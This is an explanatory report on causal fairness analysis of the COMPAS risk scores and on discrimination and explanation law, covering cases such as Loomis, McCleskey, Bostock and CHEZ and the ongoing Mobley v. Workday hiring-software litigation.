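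Leaving out a protected attribute can also disadvantage a group. In Broward County, 61% of men with a high score committed a new offence within two years, compared with 48% of women. The same rating therefore overstated women's risk. Northpointe sells a separate version for women, but the county did not use it. Rho and colleagues' causal graph has no direct path from sex to the score, and they suggest that adding one could reduce the unfairness to women.

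### Causal estimates from the Broward records

The causal question is how much a defendant's score or recorded outcome would differ if the defendant had belonged to another race, and by which routes. Plečko and Bareinboim's *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (2023) estimates this for both. In its causal graph, race may affect juvenile offences, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge. Age and sex may be correlated with race but aren't caused by it. All of these, and race itself, may affect both the COMPAS prediction and whether the person reoffends within two years. The table gives the estimates in percentage points, where a positive number means a higher rate for non-white than for white defendants.

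| Part of the gap | COMPAS prediction of high risk | Recorded reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect of race | 6.0 | −0.1 |
| Indirect effect, through offences and charge | 7.7 | 5.1 |
| Spurious part, from age and sex | 3.8 | 3.2 |
| Whole gap | 17.5 | 8.2 |

The gap in predictions is about twice the gap in recorded reoffending, and most of the excess is in the direct effect. That effect is clearly different from zero for the predictions, with a margin of error of about 3 points, but not for reoffending, where the margin is about 2.6 points. Nearly all of the spurious effect seems to come from age. *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (2023) uses the same kind of graph and attributes about 85% of the spurious variation to age and the rest to sex.

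A direct effect of 6 points does not prove that COMPAS uses race, because the graph leaves out work, schooling and drug use. COMPAS counts at least some of these, so the 6 points may well be an indirect effect through them. The paper calls the result a clear case of unequal treatment on grounds of race, which goes further than the data allow.

The cutoff can also enlarge a gap. If one person has an estimated risk of 48% and another has 52%, a cutoff at 50% puts them in different classes even though they differ by only 4 points. *Mind the Gap* separates the cutoff's contribution from the rest and finds that it is pronounced in the direct, indirect and spurious parts of the COMPAS gap. It also finds that a small minority of people account for the direct effect, which an average would not reveal.

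The most recent analysis, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai's *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026), compares black defendants with all others using three methods that don't require drawing a causal graph. One method gives extra weight to underrepresented people, such as young defendants who are not black, until the groups resemble each other. Another discards people who have no close match in the other group. The third, a *causal forest*, uses many decision trees to sort defendants into sets of similar people and compares scores within each set. Depending on the method, black defendants received scores 12% to 19% higher than comparable defendants who were not black.

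Cofone and Khern-am-nuai conclude that race causes higher scores. But they adjusted for criminal history, which removes any effect of race through arrests. Their estimate is therefore closer to a direct effect than to a total one, though it may still include effects through answers they did not adjust for. Their finding that Hispanic defendants scored 5% to 9% higher than the rest also calls for caution, because ProPublica found in its regression that Hispanic defendants were less likely than comparable white defendants to get a higher-risk score.

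| Analysis | What it assumes about race | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nabi and Shpitser | Affects the score directly and through prior convictions | Odds of a high score multiplied by 2.1 along the direct path |
| Rho and colleagues | No causal path to the score; hidden common causes possible | No effect; a spurious gap of 23 to 28 points |
| *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* | Affects offences and charge, and possibly the prediction directly | 6 points direct, 8 indirect, 4 spurious |
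| Cofone and Khern-am-nuai | Comparable to others once recorded characteristics match | Scores 12% to 19% higher |

The groups also differ from row to row. Rho and colleagues compare African-Americans with everyone else and count a score above 5 as high, while *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* compares white with non-white defendants. Even so, the results differ mostly because of the assumptions about race. Rho and colleagues' graph has no path from race to the score, which is hard to believe if policing affects prior arrests and COMPAS counts them.

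Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also argue that models like COMPAS amplify the bias in their training data. They treat ProPublica's Broward records as COMPAS's training data, but the scores in those records date from 2013 and 2014, and Northpointe had already described the working tool in 2011. Training a new model on these records shows how that model behaves, not how much bias COMPAS added to its own training data.

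Making the groups' results more equal does not necessarily remove the effects of race. In an example from Plečko and Bareinboim, three standard methods for fair prediction substantially narrowed the gap between the groups in the Broward data, but did not necessarily reduce the direct, indirect and spurious effects to zero.

### Rearrest and reoffending

Every comparison with "reoffending" in the Broward data depends on whom the police arrest. Northpointe's definition of reoffending, which ProPublica quotes from a 2009 study, is an arrest with fingerprinting, a charge and a court filing. People who reoffend without getting caught count as not having reoffended. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai point out that reliable figures exist for who gets arrested, but not for who commits crimes.

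Heavier policing of one group can make an unfair tool look fair. Suppose a tool rates 100 people in each of two groups as high-risk, and police later arrest 60 in each, so the predictive values are equal. If police catch three quarters of reoffenders in group A but only two thirds in group B, then 80 people in group A reoffended and 90 in group B (leaving wrongful arrests aside). The tool therefore gave people in group A the same rating as people in group B, even though their risk was lower.

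The indirect effect of 5.1 points on recorded reoffending may reflect this. It could also reflect real differences in conduct resulting from poverty or earlier imprisonment, or differences in how courts charge people. Arrest records cannot separate these explanations.

The same problem affects critics' argument that forcing a tool to treat groups more equally makes it less accurate, so that courts release more people who go on to commit crimes. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai answer that a tool may become worse at predicting arrests without becoming worse at predicting crime. This is a good reason to distrust the usual estimates of these effects, but it doesn't establish that they are zero. That would take a measure of actual offending, or at least an assumption about how far arrests differ from it.

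### Over 30 and Caucasian

Shmueli and colleagues pair the causal question with the explanation that a high-risk defendant would have been rated low-risk if they had been over 30 and Caucasian. If race is not an input to COMPAS, this can't be a counterfactual explanation of a COMPAS score. It can only be true of a substitute model that someone else trained on data that include race.

ProPublica's regression can serve as such a substitute. It starts from −1.526 and adds 1.308 for a defendant under 25, 0.477 for a black defendant and 0.269 for each prior offence. The total converts into a probability of a higher-risk score, and a total above 0 means a probability above 50%. One example is a 22-year-old black man with four prior offences, a felony charge and no later arrest.

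| Age and race | Total | Probability of a higher-risk score |
|---|---|---|
| 22, black | 1.335 | 79% |
| 31, black | 0.027 | 51% |
| 22, white | 0.858 | 70% |
| 31, white | −0.450 | 39% |

With a cutoff at 50%, changing only his age or only his race leaves him in the higher-risk class, but changing both moves him to the low-risk class. The explanation is therefore minimal, and because it includes race, the model must depend on race somewhere near his case. It does so at age 31, where changing his race from black to white reverses the rating.

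Unlike the regression, COMPAS would give a white man with the same answers on every line of the form the same score as the defendant, whether both were 22 or both were 31. The regression assigns race a coefficient of 0.477 because it has no data on jobs, schooling or drug use, and race partly stands in for them. The explanation is therefore accurate about the regression but would mislead a defendant about the software that rated him.

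Northpointe's guide gives a counterfactual for COMPAS, about a man of 51 who was first arrested at 33 and has several arrests for violence but a violence score of only 3. If he were 25 and had first been arrested at 16, his score would be 8. Both ages have to change because a man of 25 can't have been first arrested at 33. The example shows how heavily the score depends on age, but it doesn't show whether race had anything to do with his arrests.

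### Inferring a secret formula

Rudin and colleagues tried to reconstruct part of COMPAS from its scores. They plotted each defendant's raw score, which Northpointe converts into a score from 1 to 10, against age. The lowest raw scores at each age should belong to people with a first arrest and no other factors that raise their score. If the formula were linear in age, as Northpointe's guide presents it, these lowest scores would lie on a straight line.

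The relationship between age and raw score is piecewise linear, with a steeper decline at younger ages. Each additional year of age lowers the general raw score by about 0.056 up to age 33, by 0.032 from 33 to 50, and by 0.021 after that. The slope changes more sharply for the violence score, which drops by 0.205 a year until about age 22 and then by 0.070 a year until about 35.

They then subtracted the age component and tried to predict what remained, with and without race among the predictors. Including race hardly improved the predictions, reducing the typical error of their most accurate model from 0.520 to 0.506. They conclude that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are known, and that ProPublica found a large difference because it wrongly assumed that age had a linear effect.

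This criticism needs some adjustment because ProPublica's published regression sorts defendants into three age bands and has no linear age term. But the bands have a similar weakness, since a 26-year-old and a 44-year-old fall in the same one. If black defendants are younger within each band, some of the effect of age will look like an effect of race.

A small improvement in prediction can also correspond to a difference in scores that matters to defendants. In the linear model of Rudin and colleagues, the typical error was 0.572 without race and 0.562 with it. A raw-score difference of about 0.2 between two groups of equal size would produce this reduction. For a defendant under 33, an age difference of nearly four years changes the raw score by the same amount.

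Their data also lacked all 12 items on work and education and all 10 on drug use, and they say nobody outside the company can verify their reconstruction. An outsider can show that the published description doesn't fit the scores, as they did for age. Showing what role race plays is much harder, because a model that uses race can reproduce the scores accurately even if COMPAS doesn't use it. If a model without race also reproduces them accurately, race may still affect the scores through criminal history.

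### What a defendant may learn

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin considered how much a defendant is entitled to know about a risk score used in sentencing. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge mentioned his high COMPAS scores and sentenced him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the scores' accuracy because the company that developed COMPAS kept its method secret. He also objected that the assessment took his sex into account.

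The court rejected both arguments. It reasoned that Loomis could check the answers and records used in his report, that the score had not decided the sentence, and that considering sex made the assessment more accurate. But it required that judges receive written warnings, including that the method is a trade secret, that the scores are based on data about groups, and that some studies have questioned whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as higher-risk.

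A defendant in this position can find a wrong entry but can't show that it mattered. Rudin and colleagues describe the case of Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner in New York who discovered an error on his COMPAS form after the parole board had turned him down. He couldn't get the decision changed because he couldn't show that the error had affected his score. A counterfactual explanation would have shown whether it had. The company could have corrected only that entry, run the software again and reported both scores without revealing its weights.

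Such errors can also favour a defendant. Rudin and colleagues list people who received the lowest possible score despite long or violent records, and suspect missing or mistyped entries, though they can't rule out that the formula produced the scores correctly.

None of this would have answered a causal question for Loomis or Rodríguez. A researcher needs many defendants' inputs to estimate the effect of race on the score, and a judge cannot tell from the court's warning about minority offenders whether a particular score would have been lower for a white defendant.

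### Advice that comes too late

Counterfactual explanations of COMPAS scores often can't serve their purpose of helping people obtain a better decision, because nobody can change the age of their first arrest or undo a prior offence. Growing older improves the score, but a defendant with a bail hearing tomorrow can't wait for that. An actionability rule, which allows only explanations based on changes a person can make, would exclude nearly every explanation that mentions the main inputs.

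Work, education and drug use are more open to change. Someone on probation might find a job or finish a course, and Northpointe's guide includes separate needs scales for planning such help. But like all advice drawn from a model, advice to find a job may not work, because the employment answers may predict arrests even if a job would not make this particular person less likely to reoffend. The person's race may also affect how easily they find a job.

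Other tools include more factors that people can change. The US Bureau of Prisons uses PATTERN, which Congress called for in the First Step Act of 2018, to help decide which prisoners can use credits for earlier release. It counts completed programmes and conduct in prison as well as age and criminal history. The Justice Department's 2021 review found that PATTERN overestimated general reoffending by black, Hispanic and Asian people relative to white people. Like Northpointe's analysis, this finding comes from comparing predictions with recorded outcomes and does not measure an effect of race.

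COMPAS is still widely used, according to Cofone and Khern-am-nuai. In England and Wales, prison and probation staff use OASys, which combines age, sex and criminal history with an assessment of matters such as housing and work. Catalonia's prisons use RisCanvi. Goethals and colleagues found that a Catalan model depended on foreign status, but they had trained that model themselves on records of young offenders, so their result is not evidence about RisCanvi.

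## Which of the two questions the law asks

Laws against discrimination mostly require a rejected applicant or a convicted defendant to prove a cause in court. The cause may be the person's race or sex, or it may be a rule that an employer applies to everyone. Other laws, on personal data, credit and AI, give people a right to an explanation, which usually answers a different question.

### Treatment because of race or sex

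Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main American law on discrimination at work, forbids employers to reject someone "because of" race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Lawyers call such a rejection *disparate treatment*. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court read "because of" as a but-for test, in which a court must "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". An event can have several but-for causes, so a dismissal can violate Title VII even if sex was not the main reason for it.

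The test resembles an attribute flip, and its result depends on what else stays fixed. Clayton County had dismissed Gerald Bostock after he joined a gay softball league. The majority compared a man who is attracted to men with a woman who is attracted to men, and reasoned that an employer who dismisses only the man has treated him worse because of his sex. Justice Alito objected in dissent that the two employees differ in both sex and sexual orientation. If orientation stays fixed, the comparison is with a lesbian, and the employer would have dismissed her too.

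In software, the person who designs the form makes the same choice. If a tool has one entry for a person's sex and another for their partner's sex, changing the first entry gives the majority's comparison. If the second entry is instead for sexual orientation, changing the first gives Alito's comparison. An auditor who wants evidence for a Title VII claim has to make the majority's comparison, which may mean changing both entries.

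Since 1991, a worker can also win under Title VII by showing that race or sex was a *motivating factor*, even if the employer also had other reasons. An employer who proves that it would have made the same decision without that factor owes no damages, but a court can still order it to stop using the factor. Suppose a tool deducts one point from everyone in group 1, and an applicant who would have scored 1 scores 0 but would be rejected with either score. Changing the applicant's group would not change the rejection, so no minimal counterfactual explanation mentions the group. The deduction might still count as a motivating factor. Federal age discrimination law has no such rule, and since *Gross v. FBL Financial Services* (2009) workers have had to prove that age was a but-for cause.

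Accurate statistics are no defence to disparate treatment. Los Angeles once required women to pay more than men into its pension fund because women live longer on average. The Supreme Court held in *Manhart* (1978) that this was sex discrimination, since many women do not live longer than the average man. An employer whose hiring tool used sex as an input could not defend it by showing that this improved the predictions.

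For a tool without a group entry, a disparate treatment claim depends on intent. The invented employer's school list is disparate treatment if the employer drew it up to keep out group 1, even though an auditor has no group entry to flip, but not if the employer drew it up because it believed the schools were good. The tool's outputs are identical in both cases, so the evidence of intent has to come from emails, witnesses or the history of the list.

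### Practices that cause a disparity

Duke Power, a company in North Carolina, required a high-school diploma and passing scores on two tests for its better jobs. These requirements excluded black applicants at a higher rate than white ones, and the company had not shown that the requirements were related to the work. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court held that Title VII forbids such requirements even if the employer doesn't intend to discriminate. Lawyers call this *disparate impact*, and Congress wrote it into the statute in 1991. The worker first has to show that a particular practice causes a disparity. The employer then has to show that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by proposing a less discriminatory practice that would serve the same purpose, if the employer refuses to adopt it.

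As a rule of thumb, federal agencies treat a disparity as evidence of adverse impact if one group's selection rate is less than four fifths of the highest group's rate. The invented employer invites 50% of group 1 and 75% of group 0, a ratio of 67%, so the disparity is large enough. The school list is the practice that causes the disparity, because the gap disappears if the tool ignores schools. The employer would then have to show that graduates of listed schools do better work, and the applicant could reply that a test open to everyone would identify good workers just as well.

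This is a causal question, but the cause is the employer's practice, not the applicant's race. Nobody has to imagine the applicant as a member of another group or decide what race consists of. It doesn't matter why fewer members of group 1 attended a listed school. If the whole difference in attendance comes from region, group membership has no total effect, but the list still produces the gap.

The law and the causal measures of fairness can therefore conflict. In the last row of the table, nobody in group 1 attended a listed school, and the employer makes up for this with 2 extra points.

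| Version of the tool | Total effect of membership | Gap in invitations | Disparate treatment | Disparate impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School list; membership causes the difference in schooling | −25 points | 25 points | Only if the employer meant to exclude group 1 | Yes, unless justified |
| School list; region causes the difference | 0 | 25 points | Only if the employer meant to exclude group 1 | Yes, unless justified |
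| School list with a bonus for group 1 | 0 | 0 | Very probably | No |

The version with the bonus satisfies counterfactual fairness, but an American employer would be unwise to use it. Title VII generally bans disparate treatment, and since 1991 it has also specifically forbidden employers to adjust employment test scores by race or sex.

The federal government has largely stopped pursuing disparate impact. In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which instructed agencies to give such enforcement lower priority, according to Mills's *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (2026). In December 2025, the Justice Department also repealed its rules against disparate impact in programmes it funds, which include many police departments and courts. Neither step changes Title VII, which only Congress can amend, so workers can still sue under it, but with less federal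 help. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, had supported the plaintiff in the lawsuit against Workday and cited guidance on AI and adverse impact that it later deleted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025).

Some states have moved the other way. According to Mills, Illinois has since January 2026 banned uses of AI in employment decisions that have a discriminatory effect, and since October 2026 an employer in Connecticut can't defend itself against a discrimination claim by pointing to its use of automated technology. New York City requires a yearly independent audit of automated hiring tools. The audits cover race and sex but not age. They report each group's selection rate as a ratio of the highest group's rate, but the city sets no minimum ratio. The state comptroller found in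 December 2025 that enforcement had been ineffective.

### Direct and indirect discrimination

The European Union makes a similar division. Under its 2000 directive on racial equality, *direct discrimination* occurs when someone is treated less favourably, on grounds of racial or ethnic origin, than another person "is, has been or would be treated" in a comparable situation. The words "would be" allow a claim even when the claimant can't identify a real person who was treated better. *Indirect discrimination* occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts people of one origin at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. An employer can rarely justify direct discrimination, so whether it can justify using a proxy depends largely on which kind of discrimination the proxy counts as.

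In *CHEZ* (2015), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered a Bulgarian electricity company that had put its meters six or seven metres above the ground in one mainly Roma district, where residents could not read them, and at 1.7 metres elsewhere. The company's rule depended on the district, much as a hiring tool might depend on a postcode. The court said the practice would be direct discrimination if the company had adopted it for reasons related to ethnic origin, and otherwise might be indirect discrimination. It left the finding to the Bulgarian court.

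Using a proxy can also count as direct discrimination when the proxy follows the attribute closely enough. In *Dekker* (1990), the court held that refusing to hire a woman because she is pregnant is direct sex discrimination, since employers can refuse only women for that reason. In the invented case, only members of group 1 lack a listed school, so one could argue that rejecting people for lacking one is direct discrimination too. The argument still applies even though half of group 1 has a listed school, because most women are not pregnant either. A court might still reject the argument, since biology links pregnancy to sex, whereas the next year's applicants might include someone from group 0 without a listed school.

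Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal decided a much simpler case in 2018. A man had applied for credit to buy building materials online, and an automated system refused him. He had no record of missed payments. The lender had scored him using statistics about people who shared his sex, first language, age and place of residence. Men received fewer points than women, and Finnish speakers fewer than Swedish speakers. He would have got the credit if he had been a woman, or if his first language had been Swedish.

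Each of these statements describes an attribute flip, and together with the points table they established direct discrimination. The lender gave an otherwise identical application fewer points because it came from a man. That was enough for the tribunal, which did not need to know how the man's life would have gone had he been born a woman. The statistics behind the points were no defence, because they described how other people had paid their debts. The tribunal prohibited the practice and set a conditional fine of €100,000 to enforce the order.

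The man did not obtain this proof through ordinary customer service. Finland's Non-Discrimination Ombudsman, a public official, brought the case to the tribunal.

### From a group to one defendant

In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), the US Supreme Court assumed for the sake of argument that race affected sentences in Georgia, but refused to conclude that it had affected Warren McCleskey's. McCleskey, who was black, had been sentenced to death for killing a white police officer. His lawyers relied on a study of more than 2,000 murder cases by David Baldus and colleagues. Courts had imposed the death penalty in 11% of cases with a white victim and 1% of cases with a black victim. After adjusting for 39 other factors, the study estimated that killing a white person made a death sentence 4.3 times as likely, while being black made it 1.1 times as likely.

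The court ruled against McCleskey by five votes to four. It held that the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection required him to prove that the decision-makers in his own case had acted with a discriminatory purpose. The court accepted statistics as proof of intent in employment and jury-selection cases, but the majority thought that death sentences depend on too many people and circumstances to allow the same inference.

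Justice Brennan's dissent used the study to calculate what it implied for someone like McCleskey. Among cases about as serious as his, juries imposed a death sentence in 34% of those with a white victim and 14% of those with a black victim. Brennan concluded that nearly six in ten of the defendants sentenced to death for killing white people would have escaped it if their victims had been black:

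(34 − 14) / 34 = 59%.

The reasoning is sound if the two sets of cases are otherwise alike. Out of every 100 defendants with white victims, 34 received a death sentence. If the victims had been black, only 14 of the 100 would have. At most 14 of the 34 would therefore still have been sentenced to death, so at least 20 were sentenced to death because of the victim's race. The number could be higher, since some of the 14 might be defendants who would have received a death sentence only if the victim had been black.

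This gives a probability for McCleskey but doesn't show whether he was one of the 20. The same formula applied to rejections in the invented case gives (50 − 25) / 50, so at least half of the rejected members of group 1 would have been invited had they belonged to group 0, and the exact share is one half. An analyst can find out whether any one of them would have been invited by rerunning the tool with a listed school, provided that group membership causes the difference in schooling. Nobody could have done that with McCleskey's jury. A court deciding whether race affected one person's score therefore has less reason to rely only on a group average when a computer produced the score, as long as someone can make the company rerun the tool.

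Loomis, the Wisconsin defendant who challenged his COMPAS scores, had no such power. The constitutional rule also makes it hard for defendants to rely on comparisons of scores between groups. Since *Washington v. Davis* (1976), a disparity alone has not been enough to prove a violation of equal protection, so the error rates ProPublica reported would not have been enough even if everyone had agreed on how to interpret them.

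### Rights to an explanation

Under Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, people can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. The Court of Justice explained what this means in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her credit inadequate.

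The court held that she was entitled to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles that had actually produced her result. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. Wachter and colleagues had proposed something close to this in 2017. A company that claims a trade secret must show the material to a court or data protection authority, which then decides how much the person may see.

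Article 15(1)(h) mainly concerns decisions made without meaningful human involvement. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act goes further and lets people ask for an explanation when a high-risk AI system is used to help make a decision that significantly affects them. The explanation must cover the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The act's list of high-risk systems includes tools for screening job applicants and some tools for assessing the risk that a person will offend.

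Under the act's original timetable, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. But EU legislators agreed in 2026 to postpone the rules on the listed high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. Article 86 depends on those rules to determine which systems it covers, so applicants may be unable to use it effectively before then.

In the United States, a lender who refuses credit must send an *adverse-action notice* with the specific principal reasons. Such a notice might give "length of employment" as a reason without stating how many more years would have been enough, so it is not a counterfactual explanation. In one method described in the official commentary on the credit rules, the lender compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average among people who scored at or just above the cutoff, and reports the largest shortfalls. If the invented employer used this method, and the two groups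 were the same size, the method would give these figures for the rejected applicant.

| Input | The applicant's points | Average among applicants who score exactly 5 | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed school | 0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Python | 0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Experience | 3 | 2.1 | None |

The notice would list the school first and Python second, revealing the proxy that a rule allowing only actionable explanations would hide. But American employers have to send comparable notices only when they act on a report from an outside agency, and they need not give reasons for the score. In *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, filed in California in January 2026, applicants argue that consumer-reporting law required better disclosure of the profiles and scores a vendor made of them.

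Suppose the rejected applicant receives everything any of these laws offers, including the complete points table. The applicant then knows that a listed school is worth 2 points and that either the school or Python would have been enough for an invitation. To prove disparate impact or indirect discrimination, the applicant also needs to know how many people in each group the employer invited, and to answer the employer's justification, needs records of how graduates of different schools perform at work. A right to an explanation of one's own result does not include these facts about other people.

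The Court of Justice confirmed a similar gap in *Meister* (2012). Galina Meister, a software developer of Russian origin, had twice been rejected for a job in Germany and suspected discrimination based on her sex, age and ethnic origin. The court held that she had no right to learn whether the employer had hired someone else, or on what criteria. It added that a national court could consider an employer's complete refusal to provide information when deciding whether to presume discrimination.

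Explanations can still be useful at the start of a case. If public records show that the listed schools admit few children from group 1, an applicant who has learned about the list can point to a likely disparity.

### Mobley v. Workday

The largest test of these rules for hiring software began in February 2023, when Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued Workday, whose software employers use to collect and sort applications. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through the software and was rejected every time, once at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after applying. His applications listed Morehouse, a historically Black college, and a graduation year of 1995. He argues that software could infer his race and age from such details.

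In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination. He had not alleged facts suggesting that Workday meant its tools to discriminate, and under the case law, knowing about a disparity is not enough to show intent. Lin allowed the disparate-impact claims for race, age and disability to continue. She also ruled that a software vendor can be liable as an employer's agent if the employer has delegated the task of rejecting applicants to it. At the hearing, she had asked about a hypothetical vendor whose tool secretly screened out graduates of historically Black colleges. The employers would have no discriminatory intent because they would not know, so without this rule there might be nobody liable for intentional discrimination.

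Lin accepted the long run of rejections as enough to let the case continue, but it would be weak evidence of a cause at trial. BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), which relays a Reuters report, gives figures that the plaintiffs took from a Workday witness. Employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday's recruiting software in 2024 and made more than 27 million job offers, or about one for every 13 applications. If every application had the same, independent chance of success, about one in 2,700 people who each applied 100 times would get no offers. Such a run would be unusual for any one person, but with so many applicants it would happen to many people even if the software treated everyone alike. Real chances also vary by job and by person.

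#### The collective

On 16 May 2025, Lin allowed the age claim to proceed provisionally as a *collective action*, which people with similar claims can choose to join. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) covers people aged 40 and over who have applied through Workday since 24 September 2020 and were denied "employment recommendations". An applicant was denied a recommendation if Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application, the result was not a recommendation to hire, and either the employer received the result or the software rejected the applicant automatically. One of the tools, Candidate Skills Match, compares an applicant's skills with those in the job posting and reports the match to the employer as, for example, "strong", "good", "fair" or "low".

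According to the order, the plaintiffs must eventually prove a significant disparity, a specific practice, and a causal relationship between them. Workday had argued that the applicants differed too much in their qualifications and rejection rates to sue together. Lin answered that whether a disparate impact exists is a question about the whole group and need not be settled for each member. The injury, on this view, is having to compete on unequal terms, so even an applicant who would have been rejected anyway can ask the court to stop the practice. Individual qualifications may matter later, when the court considers damages. The plaintiffs therefore mainly need to supply a group-level estimate, the kind of evidence that was not enough for McCleskey to win.

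Certification at this stage required only plausible allegations, and its only effect was to let other applicants be notified of the case. More than 15,000 people have since joined.

#### The rulings of 2026

Workday argued that the federal age law does not protect job applicants against disparate impact, a position two federal appeals courts elsewhere have taken. Lin rejected the argument in March 2026, according to the trade publication HR Dive. In July she refused to let Workday appeal that ruling before the end of the case, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. A higher court may still decide otherwise. Defendants can also justify a practice more easily in age cases than in race cases, because the practice is lawful if it rests on a reasonable factor other than age.

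On 22 June 2026, Lin ruled that claims under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act could go ahead. The plaintiffs had alleged that Workday designs and runs its screening tools from its California headquarters, so the Act could apply to Workday's own conduct even if an applicant lived elsewhere (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*).

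Lin also allowed a disability claim by one plaintiff, Jill Hughes, who alleges that such tools can infer poor health from medical leave or from patterns typical of treatment and recovery. Like a postcode, a gap for medical treatment would be a proxy. Lin dismissed another plaintiff's new claim of discrimination against Asian Americans, and struck out a theory that Workday was liable as an employer for using the tools on its own applicants. Both rulings were procedural, because the plaintiffs had added the claim and the theory without permission.

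Three weeks earlier, the plaintiffs had lost a dispute about evidence. Maatman, Brown and Underwood describe the 29 May order by magistrate judge Laurel Beeler in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*. Beeler ruled that Workday could keep its bias tests secret. The tests were privileged because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. She also refused to make Workday hand over its customers' data on applicants, because Workday had no right to obtain those data on demand. Some of the customers had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday for the data. Beeler did order Workday to produce the workforce reports it had filed with federal agencies, since it uses the same AI tools for its own hiring.

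#### The dispute over causation

On 14 September 2026, the plaintiffs asked Lin to let them sue on behalf of classes of applicants. They contend that the tools disproportionately harm Black applicants, women, people over 40 and people with disabilities, and that Workday trains its AI on information about employers' existing workforces, so the AI may reproduce earlier bias. Workday denies both claims. The case could affect many people, given the 356 million applications and 27 million offers, but showing a disparity would require rates for each group.

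Workday replied on 10 November with two filings, one opposing the classes and one asking Lin to dissolve the age collective. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises both. Workday contends that:

- its customers, and not Workday, decide whom to reject;
- two different companies built the three features at issue, with different training data, and each customer chooses whether to switch them on;
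- for most of the 15,000 people in the collective, no evidence shows that its AI scored them at all;
- the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data that the plaintiffs had obtained did not include it, and declined to give an opinion on causation;
- applicants describe the same results, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on one of the features and from nearly 500 that had not.

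The point about the expert is potentially the most serious, because causation is one of the three things the plaintiffs must prove. Without applicants' ages, nobody can calculate the disparity, let alone prove its cause. But missing age data does not show that the tools treat older applicants equally. The plaintiffs had asked for applicant data, and the order of 29 May left them to seek it from hundreds of employers.

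Workday's comparison between employers is the right kind of comparison for a disparate-impact claim, since the cause in question is the tool. The effect of the tool on the gap between age groups is

(gap with the feature on) − (gap with the feature off),

provided that the two sets of employers are otherwise similar. Suppose, purely for illustration, that employers without the feature advance 20% of younger applicants and 18% of older ones, while employers with it advance 20% and 12%. The gap grows from 2 points to 8, so the tool accounts for 6 points. Yet 82% of older applicants at the first set of employers and 88% at the second would report rejection or silence. Declarations that describe the same results from both sets therefore can't rule out an effect of this size. They can't establish one either, and the burden of proof is on the plaintiffs.

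Workday also says that its tools evaluate job qualifications and not protected characteristics. If true, this would be a good answer to a claim of disparate treatment, but Lin has already dismissed that claim. A tool that evaluates only skills can still have a disparate impact, for example if it favours skills that younger applicants list more often. The court would then have to ask whether those skills matter for the jobs.

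Neither a counterfactual explanation for each plaintiff nor an audit that changes only names or graduation years would settle these disputes. An applicant with a "low" match might learn from an explanation which skill would have made it "strong", but not whether applicants over 40 receive low matches more often than younger applicants. Lin will hear both sides' motions on 9 March 2027.
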